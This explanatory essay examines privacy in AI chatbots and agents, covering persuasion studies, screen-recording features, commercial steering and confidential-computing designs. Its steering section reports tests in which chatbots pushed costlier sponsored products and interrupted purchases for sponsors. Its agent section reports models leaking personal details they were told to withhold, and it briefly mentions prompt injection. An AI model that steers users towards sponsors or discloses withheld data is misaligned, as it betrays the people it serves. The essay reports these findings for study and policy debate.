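The defence is awkward for OpenAI even if it succeeds. OpenAI tells users that it keeps their conversations private from advertisers, but it told the court that users had agreed to let it disclose their prompts to third parties. Both statements can be true, because those third parties need not be advertisers on ChatGPT, but few users would draw that distinction. Google offered a similar defence in the Gmail litigation and didn't persuade Judge Koh.

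### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Nora would be in more danger if a system that knew her well could talk her into things. Two large experiments from 2025 are relevant to this, and their results seem to conflict.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political proposition online for about ten minutes. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

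Participants who debated GPT-4 with the profile had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than those who debated a human opponent who had no profile of them. When GPT-4 and the human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the profile, GPT-4 did only slightly better than people, and the difference could have been chance. The 81% estimate is imprecise because only about 150 participants faced GPT-4 with a profile, and the plausible range ran from 26% to 161%. It also includes the effect of replacing a person with a machine, so the profile alone must have added less.

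*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model details about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, and by training models to tailor their arguments. Conversations with the stronger models moved opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added about 0.4 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and telling it to fill its replies with facts and evidence increased the effect by up to 27%.

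Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight on the average effect of a few personal details because their sample was much bigger. It suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to know much about people to persuade them. But a provider has far more than a few details, and neither experiment tested how much a chatbot could do with all of that information. After three years of chats, Nora's provider knows which worries keep her awake, which arguments she has rejected and how she writes when she is about to give in. Participants also had only one conversation with the model, whereas Nora may have come to trust her chatbot. And even a model without a profile could learn about participants from what they typed, so the experiments may have understated how much a profile helps.

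The experiments also gave people topics to discuss, while advertisers use personal data mainly to choose whom to approach and when. A lender doesn't need an argument written for Nora if its ad appears on the night she adds up her debts. Neither study measured the advantage of this targeting, and even a small advantage can be profitable. If personal data raises the share of people who click from 1% to 1.1%, an advertiser paying per view gets 10% more clicks for the same money.

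Researchers could test the effect of a long chat history by asking volunteers to donate their chats, as Karnam and colleagues did, and then giving a model access to them in half of the conversations. OpenAI and Meta could learn much of the answer sooner by turning personalisation off for randomly chosen users and comparing what people click and buy. If either company has done this, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

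## AI agents that read email, files and screens

Training and advertising draw mostly on what people type into a chatbot. An agent also fetches records its user never typed and then acts on them. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that ChatGPT can read the screen, click and type in apps the user allows, including on websites where the user is already signed in. A company whose software does this learns more about its users than one whose software only answers questions. It can also profit in a new way, by influencing what they buy.

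### Computer History

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI launched Computer History, an optional feature of ChatGPT's Mac app that keeps a searchable record of the user's activity. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps, and whatever apps reveal through the Mac's accessibility system, which lets programs such as screen readers work with other software. It takes no screenshots, records no sound and ignores private browsing. An earlier version, Chronicle, captured the screen, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* calls the change a deliberate correction.

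The record passes through four stages:

1. The app writes events to temporary files on the Mac, which last up to 48 hours.
2. OpenAI's servers process the events into written summaries. OpenAI says it then keeps no copy of the events unless the law requires it to, and doesn't train on them.
3. The app saves the summaries on the Mac, where they stay until the user deletes them.
4. When a summary helps to answer a question, ChatGPT adds it to the chat, sometimes with the underlying events. OpenAI may train on that chat if the user's settings allow it.

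The last stage largely undoes the limits on the earlier ones. If Nora asks what she was working on before lunch and ChatGPT mentions a divorce lawyer's fee quote, the quote becomes part of an ordinary chat log. The legal exception at the second stage also matters, because in 2025 a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats for months.

OpenAI doesn't currently use Computer History for advertising in ChatGPT, because it launched the feature on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, which have no ads. On the Free and Go plans, ChatGPT can use memories to help choose ads. If OpenAI brought Computer History to those plans, it would have to decide whether a summary of someone's day counts as a memory that can be used this way.

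The feature is off by default, and on a business account an administrator must allow it before an employee can turn it on. Users can choose which apps and sites it covers, pause it, or delete the last ten minutes, hour or day. But the summaries are unencrypted text, so Nora's husband could read them if he used her Mac account. OpenAI also warns that the feature increases the risk of prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden text that the model mistakes for instructions from its user.

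OpenAI advises people to turn Computer History off while talking to others who haven't expressly agreed to it. Few users will ask everyone who emails them. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and send Apple Messages. The person who installs it has to approve the access, but the other people in those conversations don't have to, as Fortune (2026) points out. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message before sending it, according to OpenAI's product change log, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). That can keep Nora from sending an embarrassing text, but her sister still has no say in whether OpenAI receives the messages she wrote to Nora. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same problem about family members and employers.

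### How criticism changed Recall

Microsoft had announced something similar in 2024, a Windows feature called Recall that takes frequent pictures of the screen so that people can search for things they have seen. Microsoft first planned to turn it on by default, according to Android Authority. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that the original design left passwords and financial information in unsecured text files, and that Recall captured card and social security numbers. After a backlash from users and security specialists, Microsoft postponed the launch from June 2024 to October, and then postponed it again. Recall reached the public on 25 April 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*).

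The delay produced a much safer product. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. The computer would encrypt the screenshots and keep the keys in a security chip. Software would decrypt the screenshots only in an isolated part of memory, after the user proved her identity, normally with her face or fingerprint. A filter would try to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft said it would not receive the screenshots.

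Public criticism had more effect on Recall than on WhatsApp or Facebook because Microsoft hadn't yet built a business on the data, and because security researchers could inspect the files on their own machines and show everyone what was in them. Outsiders can't inspect what happens on an AI provider's servers in the same way.

Recall collects more than Computer History, but it keeps the data from Microsoft and from anyone who merely borrows Nora's laptop. Computer History sends what it collects to OpenAI for processing and leaves the results readable on her Mac. Recall is therefore the safer design whether she is worried about her husband or the company.

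### Google's assistant in Gmail and Drive

Google already holds its users' email, so it doesn't need to ask another company for it. Naidu reports that in November 2025 Google gave Gemini's research tool access to Gmail, Drive and Chat accounts worldwide. A later feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini use email and photos to personalise its answers.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that the company doesn't train directly on people's Gmail or photos. Google says it trains on their prompts and Gemini's replies, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. For example, it trains Gemini to find a number plate but not to remember it. However, PC Gamer quotes Google's support pages as saying that it trains on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" drawn from emails and files when someone uses Gemini. The rule keeps most of an inbox out of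 training, but not excerpts from the emails a user cared enough to ask about.

Google's Keep activity setting controls whether the company can use future chats to train its models, with help from human reviewers. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people who turn it off can no longer connect Gemini to Gmail and Drive, or give Gemini tasks that need its remote browser. Nora can therefore have Gemini read her email only if she also lets Google train on her chats. OpenAI doesn't impose this condition.

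Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. It stopped using email for ads in 2017, but it now has a new reason to read the same messages, because users ask Gemini to do so.

### Rebooking a flight

Suppose Nora is flying to visit her sister on Friday, and her clinic emails to say her biopsy has moved to Friday afternoon. She asks ChatGPT to move the flight to Saturday for no more than $150 and tell her sister. She pays for a plan without ads, allows OpenAI to train on her data, and has connected Gmail, her calendar, her browser and Apple Messages. The table shows how OpenAI's published rules apply at each step of the task.

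| Step | What the agent reads | What OpenAI gets and keeps | Who else learns something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the request | Her prompt and relevant memories | The chat, until she deletes it | Nobody |
| Searches Gmail | The ticket and the clinic's letter | Details from both, if the agent uses them in the chat | Google, which supplies the emails |
| Checks her calendar | Saturday's plans, and perhaps a lawyer's appointment on Monday | Any entries that appear in the chat | Google again |
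| Compares flights while signed in to the airline's site | Fares, her account and her saved card | Browsing history and screenshots, until she deletes the chat | The airline |
| Changes the ticket, once she approves | The final price | A record of the purchase | The airline and her card company |
| Texts her sister, once she approves | Earlier messages between them | The text and any messages it drew on | Her sister |

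To carry out Nora's one-sentence request, the agent may have collected her diagnosis, her travel plans, part of her finances and her sister's messages. A human assistant would need most of the same information, but wouldn't keep screenshots of it.

Deleting all this takes several steps. OpenAI says that deleting a chat also deletes the agent's screenshots. She has to disconnect Gmail separately, and doing so leaves existing chats and memories in place, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The airline keeps its own records whatever she does.

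The rules on training have a similar weakness. OpenAI promises not to train its general models on data from a connected Google account, or use it for advertising. One exception is data "included in ChatGPT's response", which will often apply when an agent explains its choices well. If ChatGPT tells Nora, "Your biopsy is at 2 p.m. on Friday, so I chose Saturday morning", the promise no longer covers the appointment. OpenAI may then train on it, unless Nora has turned training off. On a plan with ads, the promise would no longer prevent OpenAI from using the appointment for advertising either, though OpenAI's other limits would still apply.

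The airline learns little if the agent uses the airline's ordinary website. If the airline had its own app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI could send it relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, relevant memories. The airline needs the booking code and the new date, but it could also learn about the biopsy if the model includes it as relevant.

In late 2025, models were unreliable at judging which personal details to share. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) invented users with more than 100 personal details each and gave models tasks that required sharing some details and withholding others. The worst model disclosed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. GPT-5 disclosed only 0.1% on a single task, but its total rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times, because it leaked different details on different occasions. Telling models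 to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share everything or nothing. Newer models may well be more discreet, but an agent that performs thousands of errands needs a very low error rate because a disclosure can't be undone.

### Records that used to be separate

Before Nora had an agent, her bank, clinic, email host and phone each held part of her private data. Anyone who wanted all of it had to approach several companies with different rules. By October 2026, ChatGPT could draw on connected bank accounts, credit reports, health records and iCloud mail, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI had also extended the bank connection to American users of its two plans with ads, Free and Go.

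This makes the record larger and also better evidence. Nora's card statements can confirm a $9,000 debt that a chat alone can't prove.

Agents weaken limits on court access more than they weaken other restraints. The Stored Communications Act shields emails held by Google from civil subpoenas, but it may not shield the copies an agent puts in a chat. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) classes data from connected services as "Content", the same category as prompts. An employee of the AI provider who abused his access would also find all of this data in one place.

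Providers could reduce the danger by letting an agent see only the records a task requires, as least-privilege access does for employees, and by erasing the agent's copies when the task ends. Older data holders can also impose conditions. Google forbids outside developers to use Gmail data for advertising or to train general AI models, which probably helps to explain OpenAI's promise. Google's motive is partly commercial, since OpenAI is a rival. The rule still protects users from outside developers, but not from Google itself.

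### Profit from steering

An advertiser pays to show Nora an offer, which she can ignore. An agent that chooses her hotel can book the one that pays the agent's provider. She would see no ad, only that the agent had booked a sensible hotel at a sensible price.

Suppose 50 million people each let an agent make ten bookings a year, and in 4% of those bookings the agent picks a seller who pays the provider $5 and charges the user $6 more than an equally good rival. The provider earns $100 million a year from this, while the average user loses $2.40, which nobody would notice. In the inequality adapted from Becker, G is now large, while C might be no more than a sentence in the agent's instructions.

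Providers have started to earn money from transactions. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. It said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it listed accepting payment through ChatGPT as one of the factors for ranking merchants who sold the same product. This has an innocent reason, since buying inside ChatGPT is easier, but it also favoured the merchants who paid OpenAI a fee.

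Experiments suggest that agents don't favour sponsors on their own but often do when their operator wants them to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied products' positions, prices and labels. Agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed. Their choices also depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page.

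*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) tested how chatbots behave when the company running them stands to gain from a sale. Most models put the company ahead of the user in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83% of the time, and GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored alternatives 94% of the time. Some models treated users differently according to how rich they seemed. The sponsors were invented, so the tests don't show that any provider does this to its customers, but they do show that a provider could do it without training a special model.

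Business incentives restrain a provider less when it can profit from steering users, and subscriptions only partly offset this. A subscriber who discovers that her agent takes commissions may leave, but the provider can collect both her fee and the commissions until then. A rule that no payment may affect an agent's choice would do more than subscriptions to prevent steering. The FTC could hold OpenAI to its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but a provider could avoid such enforcement by making no similar promise about bookings.

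### Catching a biased agent

The travel business has a close precedent. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American Airlines and United owned the computer systems that many U.S. travel agents used, and listed their own flights ahead of better ones. Travel agents mostly booked from the first screen. Rival airlines could see the same screens and complained, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the practice.

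When an agent books a hotel for a user, nobody else sees the screen. The agent might choose a more expensive hotel because of a commission, because the user once complained about street noise, or by chance. Another user might get a different hotel for equally good reasons. Users may miss even an obvious bias. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024), 179 people used chatbots, and many failed to notice ads in the replies. Participants also rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Personalised output therefore weakens both reputation and regulation as restraints, because both depend on somebody noticing the bias.

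Auditors could replace the shared screen with test accounts. They would invent travellers, send the agent the same request from each account, and record its choices before and after a hotel starts paying commission. Because the choices vary by chance, auditors would need about 1,600 requests before the change and 1,600 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often the agent picks the hotel. Software can send that many requests cheaply, so a regulator or consumer group could easily afford the test.

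Auditors using test accounts would miss steering aimed at people the agent knows well, because an invented traveller has no three-year history. A provider might also recognise the tests and behave better during them, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to cut emissions when tested. Volunteers could help by donating their agents' records. The best evidence would be the provider's own logs of the options an agent considered, the instructions it followed and the payments attached to each option, but a regulator would need the power to demand those logs.

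A user who distrusts her agent may still keep it, because leaving would mean losing its memories, its connections to her accounts and the tasks it runs without being asked. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. The more such an agent does for a user, the harder it is for her to leave, and the less its provider has to fear from a bad reputation. Letting users export standing instructions and scheduled tasks, as well as memories, would make leaving somewhat easier and give providers more reason to protect their reputations.

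Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that without strong privacy protections, the incentive to make money from this knowledge "will be hard to resist". Some legal scholars would address that incentive by legally requiring the provider to put its user first.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. They owe this duty because those people must reveal sensitive facts, can't easily judge the work and would suffer badly from a betrayal. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that users of many online companies are in the same position, and proposed that those companies owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

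Balkin wanted to hold a search engine to only some of a doctor's obligations. A company could still earn money from data and show ads, but it couldn't use what it knew to betray the people who had trusted it. In an article that year, he and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service, which shouldn't tell a driver that the best route runs past a pancake restaurant just because the restaurant paid it $20. An agent that takes commissions raises almost the same problem.

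Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Facebook's shareholders profit when it collects more data and holds people's attention longer, which may be bad for users. Khan and Pozen doubted that directors could serve both shareholders and users. They also thought the comparison with doctors flattered companies whose whole business depended on conflicts of interest, and feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up the companies.

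Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required a company to be loyal to its users, obeying it would no more betray shareholders than obeying a pollution limit does. He is right about the law, but Khan and Pozen are still right about incentives, because directors would gain by reading the duty as narrowly as they could.

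American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty even if a listed company owns them or software gives the advice. In 2022 three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges over such software. The software kept part of each client's money in cash, which earned income for Schwab. Clients knew about the cash, but the Securities and Exchange Commission said the firms had misstated how they set the amount and hadn't disclosed that, by their own analysis, the cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The shareholders' interest in profit didn't stop the regulator from enforcing the duty, but it apparently tempted the company to breach it, and the practice went on for more than three years.

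The proposal suits agents better than it suited social networks. Facebook never claimed to choose friends' posts on a user's instructions, whereas Nora tells her agent what she wants and lets it spend her money. If she hired a person to do the same job, the law would generally forbid that person to take a secret commission. A provider funded by subscriptions would also face less conflict between the interests of its users and shareholders than Facebook did.

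Courts would still need a workable test, because a loyal agent can reasonably pick a more expensive flight with a better connection. They could ask whether the agent would have made the same choice if nobody had paid to influence it. Auditors could test this, and a provider could use its logs to show it. The test wouldn't settle what a loyal agent should do when Nora's interests conflict with her wishes, for instance if she tells it to hide the debt from her husband.

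No law in force seems to impose a general duty of loyalty on companies that provide AI agents. India's data protection law of 2023 calls companies that control personal data "data fiduciaries", but mostly gives them ordinary duties about consent and security. In the United States, Senator Brian Schatz has introduced the Data Care Act several times since 2018, but Congress hasn't passed it. The bill was written for online services in general, which it defines broadly enough to include most agents. It would forbid providers to use identifying data to benefit themselves to a user's detriment if the use would foreseeably cause material harm, or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

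A secret commission might well offend a reasonable user, but a loss of $6 on a hotel may not count as material. The provider could also argue that it steered everyone towards the same hotel without using anyone's personal data, in which case the bill's duty of loyalty wouldn't apply. A law for agents would have to cover the choices they make as well as the data they use.

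## Systems designed so that the provider cannot read the data

A duty of loyalty would leave Nora's chats with the provider and rely on it to obey the law. A company that can't read its users' data doesn't have to resist using it, and has little to give a court or a snooping employee. Messaging companies put themselves in that position with encryption, and Google later did so by moving location histories to people's phones.

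### Encryption in WhatsApp

When Nora messages her sister on WhatsApp, her phone scrambles the text so that only her sister's phone can unscramble it. Unscrambling it takes a secret key, which her sister's phone created and never sends to WhatsApp. The company's servers carry the scrambled message between the two phones. This is called end-to-end encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines it strictly, requiring that the company learn nothing about the content, not even whether a message contains a particular word.

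Encryption doesn't hide who messages whom, or when. A court can order WhatsApp to hand over any such records it has, along with account details, but WhatsApp can't supply the text of messages without the keys. An investigator can still take the messages from the sender's or recipient's phone. Backups were another gap until 2021, when WhatsApp offered encrypted backups that rely on a hardware key vault. *Public Report* (Fernick, 2021) describes an outside review of that system by three consultants over five weeks.

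WhatsApp also writes the app, so it could release a version that copies messages before encrypting them. But researchers can examine the app on their own phones, so the company would run a real risk of being caught. Encryption therefore raises the probability of detection as well as the cost of the abuse in the inequality adapted from Becker.

### Why a chatbot is harder

The recipient of an encrypted message can decrypt it on their own phone, but a chatbot processes messages on the provider's servers. The model can't answer a question without processing its text. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted text, but they need so much extra computation that no large chatbot uses them.

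The simplest solution is to run the model on the user's own device. Knodel and colleagues recommend this whenever possible, but phones can't run the largest models. Apple therefore splits the work of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, between the device and Apple's servers. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple devices proofread text locally but sent it to the servers to be summarised. The devices didn't show users where their text was being processed, and had no setting to keep everything local.

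### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple introduced those servers, which it calls Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how they handle a request:

1. The phone attaches a token that proves it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
2. Apple's system proposes a small group of servers. Each one sends a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. This is called remote attestation.
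3. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. If the phone finds no match, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. Apple's engineers can't log in to the server remotely, and it has no general-purpose logging. It also changes its storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.
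6. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it and run a version on their own Macs.

If the system works as described, a court that ordered Apple to produce Nora's old requests would get nothing from these servers. Apple would also struggle to spy on her alone, because it can't tell which requests are hers and can't steer them to a doctored server. It would have to change the software for many people and list the change publicly.

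### What users still have to trust

Encryption can't ensure that a server deletes data. Dittmar and colleagues point out that deletion depends on the server's software, so somebody has to check what that software does. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of their source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match.

Attestation identifies a program without proving that it behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with two simulated servers that processed photographs. Both were on the approved list, passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 photographs. But one of them also secretly kept a gradient, the set of numbers a model uses to adjust itself when it learns from an example. In the simplest kind of network, for a single input x,

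weight gradient = bias gradient × x

so anyone who has both gradients can divide one by the other to recover the input. If the weight gradient is 0.1 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the pixel's value was 0.5. Husain and Nguyen recovered a small version of every photograph almost perfectly, from about 48 kilobytes of data each.

The paper doesn't claim that Apple does this, and its test didn't involve Apple's servers. A spying program on the real system would also have its own entry in the public log, but the entry would protect users only if someone reverse-engineered the program and understood it.

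Outside researchers have found faults in Apple's system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding, with the inspection tools Apple provides, a flaw that could have let an attacker tamper with a server as it started up. Dittmar and colleagues found smaller faults, such as "one-time" tokens that worked up to five times. These findings are good evidence that inspection works, but they also show that the system's guarantees were weaker than advertised until researchers found the faults.

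Users must also trust the hardware makers. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who objects that a chip manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components able to leak user data must pass checks based on hardware from at least two independent companies. That makes secret cooperation by one manufacturer less useful, but it adds companies whose mistakes could matter. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

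Users can still verify much more about these systems than about an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI says only authorised staff may read chats, but a user's phone cannot check this claim before it sends a chat.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta launched Incognito Chat in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody, "not even Meta", can read these conversations, and that Meta doesn't save them. They run on Private Processing, a system that resembles Apple's. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the public log and that another company, Fastly, runs the relay.

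Two security firms reviewed Private Processing in 2025, before Incognito Chat existed, and listed 49 issues between them, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits, one of the two, rated eight of its 28 as high severity in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Among them was a failure to guarantee that attestations were fresh, so a server could have presented an old one after its software had changed. Trail of Bits says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that several of the flaws broke WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched those.

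Google announced its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two features that use the system, both on Pixel phones. One offers timely suggestions and the other summarises recordings. Google still keeps ordinary Gemini chats, and people review some of them.

OpenAI has only planned such a system. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that Altman said in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about encrypting chats but had no timeline. That November, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) listed "client-side encryption" (encryption on the user's device) on the company's "long-term roadmap". OpenAI didn't explain how its model would read the encrypted messages. If it encrypted only the stored history, its servers would still handle readable text while answering, so users would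 also need something like attestation.

In October 2026, OpenAI launched Locked Chats, which hides chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that locking a chat doesn't encrypt it end to end, change how long OpenAI keeps it, or turn off training. The PIN could keep Nora's husband from reading her chats, but not OpenAI or a court.

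| System | Status in early December 2026 | Independent review | How people get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Researchers can inspect the software | Automatic when a device needs Apple's larger models |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Rolling out since May 2026 | Two firms reviewed the underlying system | The user starts a special chat |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use for some Pixel features | NCC Group reviewed the design, part of the cryptography and the relay | Built into those features |
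| OpenAI's client-side encryption | Announced, with no launch found | None found | Unknown |

### What the provider gives up

The clearest thing a provider gives up is the ability to train on its users' data. Knodel and colleagues conclude that a company can't train a shared model on end-to-end encrypted messages and still honestly call them end-to-end encrypted. Apple's model lagged behind its rivals when Dittmar and colleagues tested it in early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage over it of roughly 17% to 23% on a standard multiple-choice test. This doesn't show that privacy caused the gap, since the companies differ in many other ways.

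Apple has since worked around the problem by building its new models with the technology behind Gemini. Google trains on Gemini users' chats by default, so Apple's customers may benefit from other people's conversations. A private service can have a good model as long as another company collects the data. It is less clear what would happen if every provider stopped collecting it.

Remembering past conversations is also harder in these systems. Incognito Chat keeps no history on Meta's servers, and Axios notes that Apple's approach limits how much of a user's past it can draw on. A provider could encrypt memories with a key that only the user has. Nora's phone would keep the encrypted notes, pick out the relevant ones, and send them with each question to a server that deletes them afterwards. But if she lost the key, nobody could recover them. Locked Chats has a similar limit, because resetting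 a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the locked chats.

A provider could choose advertisements the same way, by sending a batch to the phone and letting software there pick one. The provider would still learn something whenever a user clicked, but it couldn't build the detailed profile that lets it charge lenders more to reach Nora.

### Privacy and the duty to watch for threats

The loss of monitoring is the hardest drawback to avoid. WhatsApp relies partly on people to report abusive messages they receive, but a chatbot conversation has no human recipient who could report it. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a chatbot that kept nothing, no employee would have seen her account, and Canada's minister couldn't have asked the company to recheck old messages. Such a system also protects the provider from scrutiny, since the families suing OpenAI would have much less evidence of what the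 chatbot told her.

OpenAI plans to keep some monitoring. Software would look for dangerous chats, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". But OpenAI also says encryption would make private conversations inaccessible even to itself. These claims can't both be fully true, because if the system can send a chat to a reviewer, OpenAI can read that chat.

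How much this exception matters depends on how often the software is wrong. In the earlier invented example, it wrongly flagged one harmless user in 10,000 each month. If every flag opened a chat to a reviewer and the errors were independent, about one user in 280 would have a chat opened within three years, or 1.8 million people out of 500 million. The other 99.6% would have real privacy but couldn't be sure of it in advance.

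The provider could instead run the check on the user's device and respond there. If Nora typed that she could kill her husband, her phone could show her a crisis line without telling anyone. That would help someone who wants help, but it wouldn't warn a victim, and a determined user could tamper with the software. If the check reported to the company, governments could demand that it search for other things. Critics raised this objection in 2021, when Apple proposed that iPhones check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Apple dropped the plan the next year.

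Limits on use can prevent some abuse without anyone reading the data. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple cut off a device's token for the day after about 1,000 requests. That would hinder someone producing spam in bulk, but not someone planning a murder, who needs only a few conversations.

There is probably no design that gives users complete privacy and also alerts the police to a killer. A government that requires providers to detect threats in every chat in effect also requires them to keep a way of reading chats.

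### Who builds these systems

Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it loses little by not reading requests and can advertise the privacy to buyers. But Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, notes that Apple's upgraded assistant, Siri, needs deep access to data that the company had walled off for years. Private Cloud Compute can keep that data from Apple, but an airline still learns what Siri sends it. The protection also does not apply when a user chooses to send a request to ChatGPT.

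Meta and Google depend on advertising, yet both have built systems that prevent them from reading users' data. They have mostly used these systems where they had little data to lose. Meta already couldn't read WhatsApp messages, so it needed such a system to offer AI summaries of them without breaking its privacy promise. Google's Pixel features extend work that the phone used to do by itself. Meta still uses ordinary conversations with its AI to choose ads. Incognito Chat is more surprising because Meta gives up conversations it could otherwise have used, though people might not have had those conversations if Meta could read them.

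Subscriptions reduce a provider's need for advertising but not its demand for training data. OpenAI sells both subscriptions and ads, and it announced its encryption plan while fighting the New York Times over 20 million chats. It has made its stronger promises to businesses. In August 2026 it told enterprise customers that it wouldn't keep their prompts after answering them or let its staff review them, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. This promise gives businesses more protection than Nora has, but less than they would have if OpenAI were unable to read their prompts.

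Knodel and colleagues argue that AI has changed the business case for encryption. Over the previous decade, companies could win customers by encrypting messages they had little use for, but now those messages could improve their products. A company that makes its customers' data unreadable to itself while the data is worth little to it will find it hard to quietly reverse that decision once the data becomes valuable.

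### A default or an option

WhatsApp encrypts personal messages by default, and Apple's devices use Private Cloud Compute by default, but Incognito Chat protects only people who choose it. Meta doesn't seem to have published how many people do, but the number is probably small, as with training settings. A default also protects people better, because when everyone's messages are encrypted, using encryption doesn't suggest that someone has a secret.

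An optional private mode has a further weakness in a chatbot, because the user has to choose it before she starts. Nora might open an ordinary chat to ask how to split a household budget, then mention the credit cards in her fourth message and the lump in her ninth. By the time she realised she wanted a private conversation, the provider would already have most of it.
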